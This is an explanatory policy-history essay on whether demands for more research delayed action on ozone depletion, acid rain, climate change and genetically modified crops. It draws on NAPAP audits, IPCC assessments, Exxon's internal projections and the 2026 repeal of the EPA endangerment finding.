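The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, says that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reports the 2022 assessment's projection that, if current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The executive summary of the next assessment is already out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

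A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to the trend. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributed its size to unusually strong winds around Antarctica, which kept very cold air over a larger area. The hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

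Regular monitoring has also exposed problems that countries' own production reports missed. In 2018 scientists detected an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11, which countries were supposed to have stopped making, as WMO's *Expanding the Watch* recounts. The Protocol also allows companies to use ozone-depleting substances as raw materials for other chemicals, on the assumption that very little escapes. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put the leakage at about 3.6% of production, compared with 0.5% in their reference case. They estimate that continued leakage at that rate could delay the recovery of ozone over the middle latitudes by about seven years. In Kigali in November 2026, the parties agreed that more monitoring stations were needed, especially in the global South, but did not agree on how to run them.

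## Acid rain: a ten-year research programme set by law

In June 1980 the US Congress ordered ten years of research into acid rain, and in October 1990 it passed the first national law designed to control it. Because the 1980 law fixed the length of the research, acid rain is the clearest test of whether a call for research delayed a decision.

### How rain acidifies a lake

When power stations burn coal, the sulphur in it turns into sulphur dioxide. In clouds, much of this gas reacts with hydrogen peroxide to form sulphuric acid. Nitrogen oxides from vehicles and power stations form nitric acid, which matters less. On the pH scale, lower numbers are more acidic and each whole unit is a tenfold difference. Kulp's 1990 article *Acid Rain* puts the pH of natural rain over temperate forests at about 5.0 and that of the most polluted rain, in western Pennsylvania, at 4.2, which means the polluted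 rain is about six times as acidic.

How acid rain affects a lake depends on the ground around it. Limestone in the soil can neutralise the acid completely, but water that runs straight off granite stays about as acidic as the rain. Lakes begin to lose species when their pH falls below 6, and few kinds of sport fish can maintain a population at a pH below 5.

Scientists understood the outline of the problem by 1980. Schindler (1992) recounts in *A View of NAPAP from North of the Border* that they had detected acid rain in North America by 1960, and that in 1972 they showed it was widespread and documented rapid losses of fish. Riordan reports in *Acid Deposition* that by 1981 many scientists in and out of government believed pollution had helped acidify several hundred lakes in the north-eastern United States and south-eastern Canada.

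But researchers had mostly sampled lakes where they expected damage. Nobody knew how many of the thousands of other lakes were damaged, or how many would be if emissions continued. It was also hard to predict how much less acid would fall on New York if power stations in Ohio burned cleaner coal.

### A deadline without a trigger

The U.S. Congress was encouraging alternatives to foreign oil, some of which, as NOAA noted, could make acid rain worse. It therefore put the *Acid Precipitation Act of 1980* inside a larger energy law. The Act created what became the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program, run by a task force of twelve federal agencies, four national laboratories and four presidential appointees. The task force had to find out which emissions caused acid rain, how the pollution travelled, what it did to lakes, crops, forests and buildings, and what the remedies would cost.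 It had to report to the president and Congress every January, with any recommendations it had developed.

One of the Act's stated purposes was to use the results to limit emissions, but only as far as existing law allowed. Under another clause, nothing in the Act gave any agency new power to regulate. The Act therefore set a ten-year deadline for the research but none for a decision, and it did not require anyone to act on the findings.

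The law on ozone was different because, from 1977, the Clean Air Act required the EPA to regulate any substance that it judged likely to harm health or welfare by affecting the stratosphere. A lawsuit based on that clause pushed the agency back into action on chlorofluorocarbons, as Pielke and Betsill (1997) note in *Policy for science for policy*. They argue that the acid rain programme also had a workable link between science and policy, which its managers ignored and nobody sued to enforce. But a lawsuit under the 1980 Act could probably have forced the programme only to write a report, not to cut emissions.

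Congress had planned to spend $5 million in the first year and at most $45 million over the next nine, unless it later voted for more. It did, and reports of the final cost range from $537 million to about $600 million.

### The case for waiting

In August 1980 the United States and Canada agreed to negotiate a treaty on cross-border air pollution. The talks broke down in 1982. Canadian scientists had proposed a limit of 20 kilograms of sulphate per hectare per year in rain and snow, because they had found acidic lakes only where more than that fell. The Americans replied that some Scandinavian lakes were acidic at 10 kilograms, and refused to use the few lakes anyone had studied to estimate total damage.

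Riordan, an EPA scientist who took part in the negotiations, presents this as an honest scientific disagreement. Schindler, a Canadian lake ecologist, writes that the Reagan administration had replaced experienced American negotiators with little-known junior scientists, most of them sceptical that acid rain was a problem. Both accounts may be accurate. The American objections were reasonable, but they concerned where to set the limit and how extensive the damage was. Both sides agreed that airborne sulphur had probably acidified a number of lakes.

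In Congress, members from New England, New York, Minnesota and Wisconsin wanted cuts in sulphur dioxide emissions. Members from Midwestern states that mined and burned high-sulphur coal opposed them, as did President Reagan. According to Riordan, opponents said that controls might cost $4 billion a year for up to twenty years. They first wanted to do more research and see what a recent 27% fall in emissions would achieve. Their case depended on assuming that important facts were missing, that research could supply many of them within the decade, and that widespread damage was unlikely in the next five to ten years.

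This was a proper argument for delay, and it turned out to be partly right, since many lakes deteriorated less in the 1980s than scientists had feared. Schindler attributes the smaller decline to earlier clean-air rules, which were still reducing emissions.

Officials were considering pollution controls when President Reagan chose research. *Transboundary Acid Rain Controls* (Reagan Library), a White House draft for a December 1983 meeting, proposed that he announce talks with Canada on reducing the pollution. According to Lou Cannon's biography, quoted in OnTheIssues' *Ronald Reagan Environment*, the EPA wanted a major budget commitment to tackle the causes of acid rain. The president's budget office attacked the plan as wasteful, and Reagan, who questioned the science and was reluctant to put new restrictions on industry, rejected it. *More of the same on acid rain* reported that his next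 budget doubled research funding to $55.5 million and included no controls.

Reagan's own envoy on acid rain, former transportation secretary Drew Lewis, was the first to lose patience. "We can't keep studying this thing to death," he said in January 1986, according to Time's *Acid Rain Calling for a $5 Billion Remedy*. He and his Canadian counterpart proposed spending $5 billion on cleaner ways to burn coal, with industry paying half. Reagan endorsed the plan that March and a year later asked for the government's half, but he still proposed no limit on emissions.

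The administration cited the pending research as one of its reasons for delay, but cost and regional interests would probably have blocked a law anyway. The House committee responsible for clean air could not agree on any amendments between 1981 and 1984, and acid rain was only one of several issues dividing it.

### The assessment due in 1985

The programme had promised to publish assessments drawing its results together for policymakers in 1985, 1987 and 1989. By February 1987 it had spent about $303 million and had not published the first, according to *Acid Rain* (1987), an audit by the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress.

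A draft had existed in late 1985. Staff who worked on it told the auditors they could have released it that December, though other officials thought parts were poor. Laurence Kulp, a geochemist who had just arrived from private industry as director of research, decided to rework it extensively. He promised it for spring 1986, then October, then the end of the year, and then June 1987. The annual reports were also late, by five to thirteen months in every year but the first.

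None of those reports made recommendations. In April 1986 the head of the EPA told a Senate committee that the administration did not believe it could reasonably decide on further controls "given the uncertainties in the science", which the research programme it ran was supposed to reduce.

The auditors also found that the programme had cut back the work on economic effects that the Act required. The 1985 draft had estimated the damage to buildings and materials at between $0.7 billion and $6.7 billion a year, and the loss to anglers in the Adirondack Mountains of New York at between $0.7 million and $12 million. Outside reviewers judged the materials estimate unreliable. The programme then largely stopped the work instead of funding better estimates, and moved the money to natural science. It also stopped funding models that would link the cost of a given cut in emissions to the damage prevented.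 Officials told GAO that scientific research was more important at that stage.

The first assessment finally appeared in September 1987. Its scientific chapters won respect, but critics objected that the executive summary was far more reassuring than the chapters. The summary emphasised lakes with a pH below 5, although biologists had already recorded species losses in lakes with a pH below 6. Schindler's team had acidified a Canadian lake from pH 6.5 to 5.05, and the lake had lost about a third of its species. Schindler pointed out that the lake was undamaged by the summary's standard. Kulp resigned, and a representative of the programme later withdrew the summary at a congressional hearing.

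Kulp was still defending his conclusions in 1990, when he wrote that damage ranged from negligible for crops to modest for some lakes, and that only 10% of the fishable lake area in the Adirondacks had a pH below 6. Because this percentage was based on area, one large healthy lake could outweigh many small acidic ones. His claim about crops had stronger support, since experiments had found no harm even at ten times the acidity of rain at the time.

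### What Congress knew in 1990

The politics changed before the research was finished. George H. W. Bush promised action on acid rain in his 1988 campaign and sent Congress a bill in 1989. That year George Mitchell of Maine, a state downwind of the power stations, replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, as Senate majority leader.

By then legislators had the 1987 assessment, and a survey of lakes chosen by statistical sampling had answered one of the main objections of 1982. In November, GAO's *Air Pollution* (1989) reported that the causes of acid rain were fairly well understood, but that its effects on forests and buildings remained uncertain. Much of the report was about the programme's elaborate computer model of how pollution moves through the air. Scientists would not finish evaluating the model until at least 1992, but GAO said that Congress need not wait for it. The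 bills would cut sulphur dioxide in two phases. The programme's own experts were confident that existing models could guide a first cut of up to 25%, and better results could inform the second.

The Senate passed its bill in April 1990 and the House in May, before the programme's final assessment was due in September. Bangor Daily News' *10-year study says acid rain a problem, but not a disaster* reported that both sides embraced the final draft. The coal industry said the draft proved there was time for cheaper solutions, while an EPA official said it clearly linked sulphur emissions to environmental damage. Bush signed the law on 15 November.

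So the final assessment came too late to shape the main bills, though lobbyists could still quote it. Pielke and Betsill quote a former head of one of the sponsoring agencies, who thought the Bush administration had been in no hurry to publish because the report did not support every part of its plan. In 1986 the Reagan administration had called the science too uncertain for a decision. Congress made the decision in 1990 without the report that was meant to settle the matter, which suggests that uncertainty had not been the main obstacle.

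### Thirty per cent in Europe

European governments had already acted on much the same evidence. In Helsinki in July 1985, they opened a treaty for signature, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1985). Countries that joined had to cut their sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing their borders, to at least 30% below the 1980 level by 1993. They also agreed to study whether further cuts were needed. The treaty required a first round of cuts before anyone knew exactly how much reduction each lake or forest needed.

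Twenty-one countries took part. According to InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental treaties, all of them met the target, and together they cut their emissions by more than half.

The treaty was only partly responsible for the fall in emissions. Several countries had decided on such cuts before signing, France was replacing coal with nuclear power, and much of eastern Europe's heavy industry collapsed after 1989. Countries that expected the cuts to be expensive, including Britain and Poland, did not join. West Germany had also acted partly out of a fear that its forests were dying, which proved exaggerated. Even so, the Europeans relied on evidence that Americans also had.

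### Two verdicts on the programme

Milton Russell, an economist who chaired the board that reviewed the programme, wrote in 1992 that it had helped bring the country to a decision. A year later, in *NAPAP*, he called its influence on the final legislation virtually nil and described the programme as "a long-term scientific success and a short-term policy disappointment". The two judgements are compatible if the research gradually made it harder to deny that acid rain did damage, while the final report changed little. In a later report to Congress, the programme credited both its research and its final assessment with much of the scientific basis for the 1990 law (NAPAP, 1998). The dates support this claim for the research but hardly for the assessment.

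Schindler judged the programme more harshly. He wrote that officials used the slogan "not enough is known" to justify both lavish research budgets and the delay of controls, and he called the results a mediocre return on $570 million. He was an outsider whose colleagues had failed to get money from the programme, so he was not a neutral judge, but he did praise some of its work. Researchers had used fossils of tiny algae in lake mud to reconstruct past acidity, and showed that most of the sensitive Adirondack lakes had become more acidic during the twentieth century. The timing fitted acid rain and ruled out land-use changes, which sceptics had suggested as the cause. Schindler feared that the federal climate research programme, created in 1990, would repeat the acid rain programme's failings.

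Edward Rubin and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University criticised the programme more for its choice of questions than for the quality of its work. *Benefit-cost implications of acid rain controls* credits it with significant science but finds key gaps in the information on the benefits and costs that mattered most for policy. Russell's board had reached a similar conclusion, reporting that less than 10% of the money went to assessment and that Congress had little information on the effects of acting sooner or later when it had to choose. Levin (1992), in *Orchestrating Environmental Research and Assessment*, quotes the board's view that "there should not be many NAPAPs in the nation's future".

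### What the controls achieved

The 1990 law aimed to cut annual sulphur dioxide emissions by ten million tons from the 1980 level. It gave power stations a limited number of permits, each allowing one ton of emissions, which they could trade or save. Suppose one plant can remove a ton for $200 and another for $600. If the first removes an extra ton and sells its spare permit to the second, total emissions stay the same and the two plants together save $400. The limits applied to the largest plants from 1995 and to most others from 2000.

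In 1995 the plants in the scheme emitted about 40% less than their permits allowed. Power-station emissions fell from 17.3 million tons in 1980 to 8.9 million by 2007, which met the final cap three years early.

The controls also cost much less than expected. Chestnut and Mills estimated in 2005 that they would cost about $3 billion a year by 2010, less than half the 1990 forecast. Trading accounts for some of the saving, and cheaper rail freight for another large part. Cheaper freight let Midwestern plants buy low-sulphur coal from Wyoming, and would have reduced some emissions even without the law. Studying lakes could not have revealed these lower costs, yet opponents' high cost estimates had contributed at least as much to the deadlock as doubts about the lakes.

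The estimate of benefits changed even more. Sulphur dioxide also forms fine particles that people breathe in. Chestnut and Mills put the annual benefits in 2010 at about $122 billion, mostly from fewer early deaths. That figure depends on the dollar value they assigned to a life and on the assumption that sulphate particles are as deadly as other fine particles, but even a tenth of it would be four times the cost.

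The programme had hardly studied the effects on public health. The 1980 Act named public health among its concerns but left it off the list of economic effects to assess, and none of the seven research groups covered it. More money might not have produced the answer much sooner. One of the decisive studies followed more than 8,000 adults in six American cities from the mid-1970s, and its results could not be published until 1993 because enough of the participants had to die first. Even with an accurate count of the lakes, a legislator in the 1980s who compared $4 billion a year in costs with the programme's estimate for Adirondack fishing, $12 million at most, would have had good reason to vote against controls.

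## Climate change: decades of assessment alongside slow policy

In July 1979, a year before Congress ordered its ten-year study of acid rain, nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, which traps heat, and the White House had asked how well anyone could predict the effect on the climate. In the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), the group estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the earth by about 3°C, and probably by between 1.5°C and 4.5°C.

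Verner Suomi, who chaired the board that oversaw the study, wrote in a foreword that the oceans would slow the visible warming and that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

### A range that hardly narrowed

Doubling carbon dioxide would by itself warm the earth by only about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which also traps heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. Clouds change too, and scientists did not know by how much. If these feedbacks return a fraction *f* of any warming as further warming, the total is 1.2/(1 − *f*). That gives 2.4°C when *f* is 0.5, 3°C when it is 0.6 and 4°C when it is 0.7, so a small error about clouds changes the total a lot. Charney's group had results from only two teams of modellers, ranging from about 2°C to nearly 4°C, and widened that range by roughly half a degree at each end.

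Since 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that reviews climate research, has issued its own estimates.

| Assessment | Eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide | Human role in the warming so far |
|---|---|---|
| Charney, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C | Not assessed |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1.5–4.5°C | Warming could be largely natural |
| IPCC, 1995 | 1.5–4.5°C | Evidence suggests a discernible human influence |
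| IPCC, 2001 | 1.5–4.5°C | Humans likely caused most recent warming (over 66%) |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5°C | Very likely (over 90%) |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | Extremely likely (over 95%) |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4°C | Unequivocal |

The estimated range for climate sensitivity, the warming expected from a doubling of carbon dioxide, barely changed for four decades. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change narrowed it by combining several kinds of evidence, including cloud measurements, the warming since the nineteenth century and the climates of the distant past. Over the same period, scientists went from being unable to tell whether people were warming the planet to having no serious doubt about it. Whether research reduced the uncertainty therefore depends on whether a government was waiting to learn if people were causing the warming or how much warming to expect.

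The size of the warming did matter for policy. Suppose a government in 1979 wanted to limit the eventual warming from carbon dioxide to 2°C. If doubling the concentration causes *S* degrees of warming, the highest concentration that meets this goal is 280 × 2^(2/*S*) parts per million, where 280 is the pre-industrial level. The concentration in 1979 was about 337 and rising by roughly 1.5 a year. At that rate, it would reach the limit in about 30 years if *S* is 4.5 (a limit of 381), 70 years if *S* is 3 (444) and nearly 250 years if *S* is 1.5 (706).

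A precise figure would thus have been very useful, but it came too late. The carbon dioxide concentration grew faster than it had in 1979 and passed 381 ppm around 2006, fifteen years before the range narrowed much. Nobody could have been sure in 1979 that progress would be so slow. By 1995, after the IPCC had twice repeated Charney's range, a government had good reason to doubt that a few more years of research would produce a precise figure.

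### From *Changing Climate* to the research programme

The 1980 energy law that created the acid rain programme also ordered the National Academy of Sciences to study carbon dioxide. The academy's committee, chaired by the physicist William Nierenberg, published *Changing Climate* in October 1983. It accepted Charney's range and expected carbon dioxide to reach about double its recent level in the third quarter of the twenty-first century. But it did not think the evidence justified moving away from fossil fuels yet. It judged that the benefits of what people would learn in the coming years would outweigh the harm from not acting.

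That was an explicit bet that more information would be worth the wait. It was defensible, since nobody had yet detected the warming and the alternatives to fossil fuels were expensive, but the committee did not specify what would end the wait. Historians disagree about whether Nierenberg played down the danger or fairly reported his committee's view.

Seven years later Congress passed the Global Change Research Act of 1990, which created a research programme across federal agencies. The political scientist Roger Pielke, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the Act, recalls in *Trump Comes for Climate Research* (The Honest Broker, 2025) that it passed unanimously because its supporters wanted different things from it. Scientists hoped for money, Democrats hoped the findings would stimulate action, and Republicans saw research as a substitute for other climate policy. The Act required a scientific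 assessment at least every four years but, like the acid rain law, did not oblige anyone to act on the results.

The Act also promised policymakers "usable information". In *Usable information for policy* (1995), Pielke found that the White House committee in charge had not delivered it, which was one reason the government replaced the committee in 1994.

### A clause against waiting

The United Nations climate convention, agreed by governments in 1992, directly addressed the argument that research should come before action. Article 3 says that "lack of full scientific certainty" should not be a reason for postponing measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. The same sentence says that measures should be cost-effective.

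The clause removed one argument for delay, but it did not specify which measures countries should take, how much evidence of a threat was enough, or what would happen to a country that waited. A government could also accept the clause and still object to the cost of any particular measure. The convention asked rich countries to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but did not bind them to do so. American emissions rose by about 14% over the decade.

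In 2015 a Dutch court drew on the clause when it ordered the government to cut emissions to at least 25% below the 1990 level by 2020. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in 2019, mainly on human-rights grounds.

The United States ratified the convention in 1992. In March 2001, President George W. Bush wrote to senators that he opposed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set binding targets for rich countries, and would not limit carbon dioxide from power stations. Despite the clause, he gave the "incomplete state of scientific knowledge" as one of his reasons.

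### More research after an answer

In May 2001 the White House asked the Academy what scientists knew about climate change. The Academy replied within a month that temperatures were rising and that human activities were probably the main cause. Bush then announced a Climate Change Research Initiative, which his administration merged with the existing programme in 2002. The combined programme's draft plan concentrated on reducing uncertainty. In 2003 the EPA refused a petition to limit greenhouse gases from cars, partly because it thought the science too uncertain.

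*Wanted*, a 2003 essay by Pielke and Daniel Sarewitz in Issues in Science and Technology, criticised the draft and set out the main case against the programme. The United States had spent more than $20 billion on it in thirteen years, half of it on satellites and other hardware in space. In 1989 Senator Al Gore had argued that better research would "build the broader and stronger political consensus", but the dispute had become harder to resolve. "For politicians, research itself served as action," they wrote. They thought the science was strong enough to justify a response, and that officials needed research that gave them more options, such as cheaper clean energy and better protection against floods and storms. Yet American spending on energy research had fallen by almost two-thirds, after inflation, since the late 1970s.

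Some of this criticism is hard to dispute, since the US Climate Change Science Program acknowledged in its final 2003 plan that it had invested much less in assessment and decision support than in research. But the planning began under President Clinton, according to the National Academies' *Accomplishments of the U.S. Global Change Research Program* (2017), so Bush's wish for delay cannot account for the whole plan.

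Defenders of the programme point to what scientists learned. The National Academies credit it with improving observation of the earth, climate models and the understanding of how carbon moves between air, land and sea. Pielke and Sarewitz also praised the science, so the two sides mostly disagree about whether it helped anyone make decisions.

Climate research later contributed to a federal rule, after the critics had written. This happened once another law, the Clean Air Act, required the government to draw a conclusion from the research. In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases were air pollutants under the Act, and that the EPA could not refuse to act merely because some uncertainty remained. The agency had to decide whether the gases endangered the public, unless the science was too uncertain for a reasoned judgement. In 2009 it found that they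 did, relying largely on assessments by the IPCC, the Academy and the federal programme. The first national limits on greenhouse gases from new cars followed in 2010.

Thirty years had passed since Congress first ordered a study of carbon dioxide. The main control has still not come.

### What Exxon's scientists projected

Oil companies had their own reasons to stress the uncertainty, and Exxon also employed climate scientists. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications from the company. Twelve of these, dated between 1977 and 2003, contained 16 projections of global temperature in all. Company scientists produced 12 of the projections with their own models, usually with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside research.

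Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures recorded up to 2019, or up to its final year if that came earlier. They counted a projection as accurate if known uncertainties could explain the difference. They then repeated the comparison with the warming per unit of extra heat trapped, so that a good climate model would not fail because its user had guessed future emissions wrongly.

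On the first test, 10 of the 16 projections (63%) were accurate. Several were high and low versions of the same forecast, and when the researchers counted each graph or table once, 10 of 12 (83%) passed. On the second test, 75% passed by either count. On average, the company's scientists projected warming of 0.20°C per decade, about the same as academic and government scientists did.

The researchers also calculated a skill score, which is 100% for a perfect forecast and zero for one no better than predicting no warming. A forecast scores 75% if its typical error is a quarter of the error from predicting no warming. The company's projections averaged 67% on both tests, and those from its own models scored 72% and 75%. The projections that climate scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66% on the first test.

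The accuracy test is somewhat lenient, because a projection with wide error bars passes more easily than a precise one. Supran and Oreskes have also advised on lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell those companies' shares. But anyone can check the projections against the temperature record, and the company's public statements are hard to reconcile with them. In 2000, when the company's scientists had been making reasonable predictions for about twenty years, its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that people lacked "a sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions".

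This is good evidence of manufactured doubt, but weaker evidence that Exxon's silence kept governments ignorant. Five of the twelve documents were published papers, and the internal forecasts matched those that governments already had from Charney and others. Exxon could delay policy by influencing voters and legislators, but the EPA would have learned little new if the company had been honest.

The pollster Frank Luntz gave Republicans similar advice in a 2002 memo, warning that the scientific debate was closing against them. He thought voters would change their views if they came to believe the science was settled, so he advised politicians to "make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue in the debate". The memo shows that at least one strategist saw uncertainty as politically useful, much as Panzer had in the tobacco industry thirty years earlier. But the United States had already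 rejected the Kyoto Protocol when Luntz wrote it. In 2019 he told senators that he had been wrong about climate change.

### Would certainty have been enough?

In addition to citing the science, Bush wrote in his 2001 letter that the Kyoto Protocol would seriously harm the American economy and that it exempted most of the world, including China and India. The Senate had made the same two objections in July 1997, when it voted 95–0 against joining any treaty with those faults. It did not cite scientific uncertainty. In 1993, a tax on the energy content of fuels had passed the House but failed in the Senate, largely because manufacturers and senators from energy-producing states opposed the cost.

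The objection about other countries reflects a problem that would exist even if everyone agreed on the science. Suppose cutting emissions by a ton costs $30 and prevents $100 of damage worldwide, and ten identical countries share the damage equally. A country that cuts a ton alone pays $30 to save itself $10. If all ten cut a ton, each pays $30 and saves $100. Each country would therefore like the others to cut while it does nothing, which economists call *free-riding*. If research showed that the damage was twice as bad, a country acting alone would save $20, still less than the $30 it pays. Controls on chlorofluorocarbons were easier partly because the United States stood to gain from them even if no other country acted.

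Dependence on fossil fuels made cutting emissions more expensive. They supplied about four-fifths of the world's energy in 1990 and still do. Power stations last for decades, so rapid cuts would have meant scrapping equipment whose cost was already sunk. There was also no cheap substitute. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* puts the price of solar panels in 1975 at about 400 times the recent price, and argues that cheaper technology made stricter policies possible. Subsidies also helped lower the price, so earlier policy could have made panels cheaper sooner.

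If uncertainty had been the main obstacle, governments should have acted as it declined. The record is mixed. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, and Norway and Sweden followed in 1991, when the IPCC still thought the warming might be natural. But in 2019 Norway's emissions were only slightly below their 1990 level. Worldwide emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since 1990, even as scientists became nearly certain of the cause.

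According to the American Institute of Physics, opposition to regulating greenhouse gases became obligatory for Republican politicians in the United States in the early twenty-first century. By then the scientific case was stronger than when a Republican president signed the climate convention.

Uncertainty probably slowed American policy in the 1980s and early 1990s, when it was real and *Changing Climate* gave officials a respectable reason to wait. The uncertainty also made later opposition easier to defend. But cost and free-riding would have caused a long delay anyway, and climate research could not have removed either obstacle.

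### Can more science make a dispute worse?

Sarewitz argues that science can give each side of a dispute its own legitimate facts, which he calls an "excess of objectivity". His point applies especially well to climate change because the problem involves energy, weather, farming, land use and economic growth, and research in each field can support a different response. In a debate over storm damage, one side can cite models in which warming makes storms worse and argue for cutting emissions, while the other can cite studies showing that losses have grown mainly because more people build in dangerous places and argue for changing building rules.

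Sarewitz draws a comparison with the American presidential election of 2000, which depended on a margin of 537 votes in Florida out of almost six million. Experts could have spent years studying voting machines and unclear ballots without agreeing on the count. Courts settled the election in 36 days, and most people accepted the result. He concludes that politics must deal with the conflict over values before science can help much.

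One episode strongly supports Sarewitz. Thermometers on the ground showed more warming than satellites measured higher in the atmosphere, and sceptics often cited the difference. Reconciling the two records was the first goal in the US government's 2003 research plan. Sarewitz predicted in 2004 that doing so "would not really solve anything". In 2006 the research programme reported that scientists had found errors in the data and that the global discrepancy had disappeared. American policy did not change as a result.

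Lövbrand and Öberg (2005), in *Comment on "How science makes environmental controversies worse"*, accept much of Sarewitz's diagnosis but object to his remedy. Sarewitz wants scientists to step back while politicians argue about values, which assumes that people can separate facts from values after all. Lövbrand and Öberg would rather have scientists openly discuss how provisional their findings are and how social assumptions shape them.

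A more practical reply is that people cannot decide how much they value preventing a danger they have never heard of, and they learned about this one from science. Research also rules out some positions, such as the belief that the warming was natural, which a careful person could hold in 1990 but not by 2021. Research did not settle who should pay, but it allowed the EPA to make its 2009 finding. *The Trouble With Climate Science* (2010) points out that the controversy was more bitter than ever after twenty years and $25 billion of research. That doesn't show that the research was responsible, because the parties were moving apart on many other subjects too.

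### Uncertainty as a reason to repeal

In July 2025 the EPA proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The same day, the Energy Department published a report by four scientists and an economist, all critics of mainstream climate assessments. They argued that warming from carbon dioxide appeared to do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that very strict emissions cuts might do more harm than good. More than 85 climate scientists replied that the report misrepresented the research. In September the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was beyond scientific dispute.

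The department disbanded the group. On 12 February 2026 the EPA rescinded the finding anyway, arguing mainly that the Clean Air Act did not authorise it to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles. It also argued that such rules would be futile because they would barely affect the climate.

In *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, Menton (2026) quotes a court motion that gives the challengers' account of the change. According to the motion, the EPA first based its futility argument on the Energy Department's report, then said it was not relying on the report and used instead an analysis that nobody outside had seen. The challengers also say a federal court found that the group had violated transparency laws. Menton, who supports the repeal, considers the group's members some of the best people in the field and the motion a stalling tactic. On either view, the agency used scientific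 doubt to support its proposed repeal but chose not to rely on it to defend the final decision.

A coalition that includes Massachusetts and California asked a federal appeals court in March to review the repeal, and the case was still pending on 19 November 2026 (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*). Unless a court suspends the repeal, carmakers face no federal limits on greenhouse gases in the meantime. The EPA also repealed its 2024 carbon limits for power stations on 14 September and proposed to remove all the remaining ones (Jones, 2026, *EPA Power Repeal Draws New Court Challenges*). States, cities and health groups have challenged that repeal too.

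Earlier administrations that called the science uncertain also funded more research. In April 2025 the Trump administration cancelled a consulting firm's contract to help produce the next national climate assessment. Pielke notes that the cancellation did not end the research programme's funding, and that the 1990 Act still requires an assessment at least every four years. The most recent assessment appeared in 2023.

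## Genetically modified crops: research demands that kept products off the market

Farmers usually may not plant a new genetically modified crop until a regulator approves it, whereas power stations kept burning coal while governments studied the climate. Requiring more studies before approval therefore keeps the crop out of the fields longer. If the crop is safe and useful, farmers and consumers lose its benefits in the meantime.

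A genetically modified crop carries DNA that scientists have changed in a laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species. Most genetically modified crops now grown can survive a weedkiller, make a protein that kills certain insects, or do both. The protein comes from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt).

### The pause of 1974

Scientists who had helped develop recombinant DNA methods, which combine genetic material from different organisms, were the first to ask for a pause. In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses. Most laboratories used a strain of *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut, and nobody knew whether an altered strain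 could escape and spread disease.

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with a set of precautions. Experiments that seemed more dangerous required more secure laboratories and bacteria less able to survive outside them. A few experiments stayed off limits. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, turned the scheme into guidelines in June 1976.

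The institutes relaxed the guidelines as evidence accumulated. In a test published in 1979, government scientists put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into *E. coli*, then fed the bacteria to mice or injected them. The mice did not become infected. By the early 1980s most experiments needed few special precautions, and in 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria. The pause had covered a short list of experiments, and the people who gave them up were eager to resume, so they had good reason to find out quickly whether the danger was real.

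Critics objected that the scientists had also chosen which questions to discuss. The organisers left biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda, and participants paid little attention to the deliberate release of modified organisms outdoors. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. The historian Susan Wright later argued that treating the problem as one of laboratory containment made it something molecular biologists could solve themselves.

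In 1976, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried a different procedure, stopping the riskier work at its universities for several months while a board of residents heard evidence. The board let the research proceed with some extra safeguards, so a wider debate did not have to end in a ban. The questions that Asilomar had left out came up again when companies began planting modified crops in open fields and patenting them.

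### Europe stops deciding

American farmers began planting modified crops on a large scale in 1996. In March of that year, after years of assurances that beef was safe, British ministers admitted that the cattle disease BSE had probably spread to people. Many Europeans stopped trusting official statements about food. The European Union had approved a few modified crops but stopped approving new ones after October 1998. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals until the EU had laws on labelling the products and tracing them through the food chain.

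A month earlier, a laboratory experiment at Cornell University had given opponents new evidence. Of the monarch butterfly caterpillars kept on leaves dusted with Bt maize pollen, 44% died within four days. American researchers then measured how much of this pollen reached the wild plants that monarchs eat. In 2001 they reported that the risk from the common types of Bt maize was negligible, but that the pollen of one less common type was much more toxic. The makers of that type let its registration lapse.

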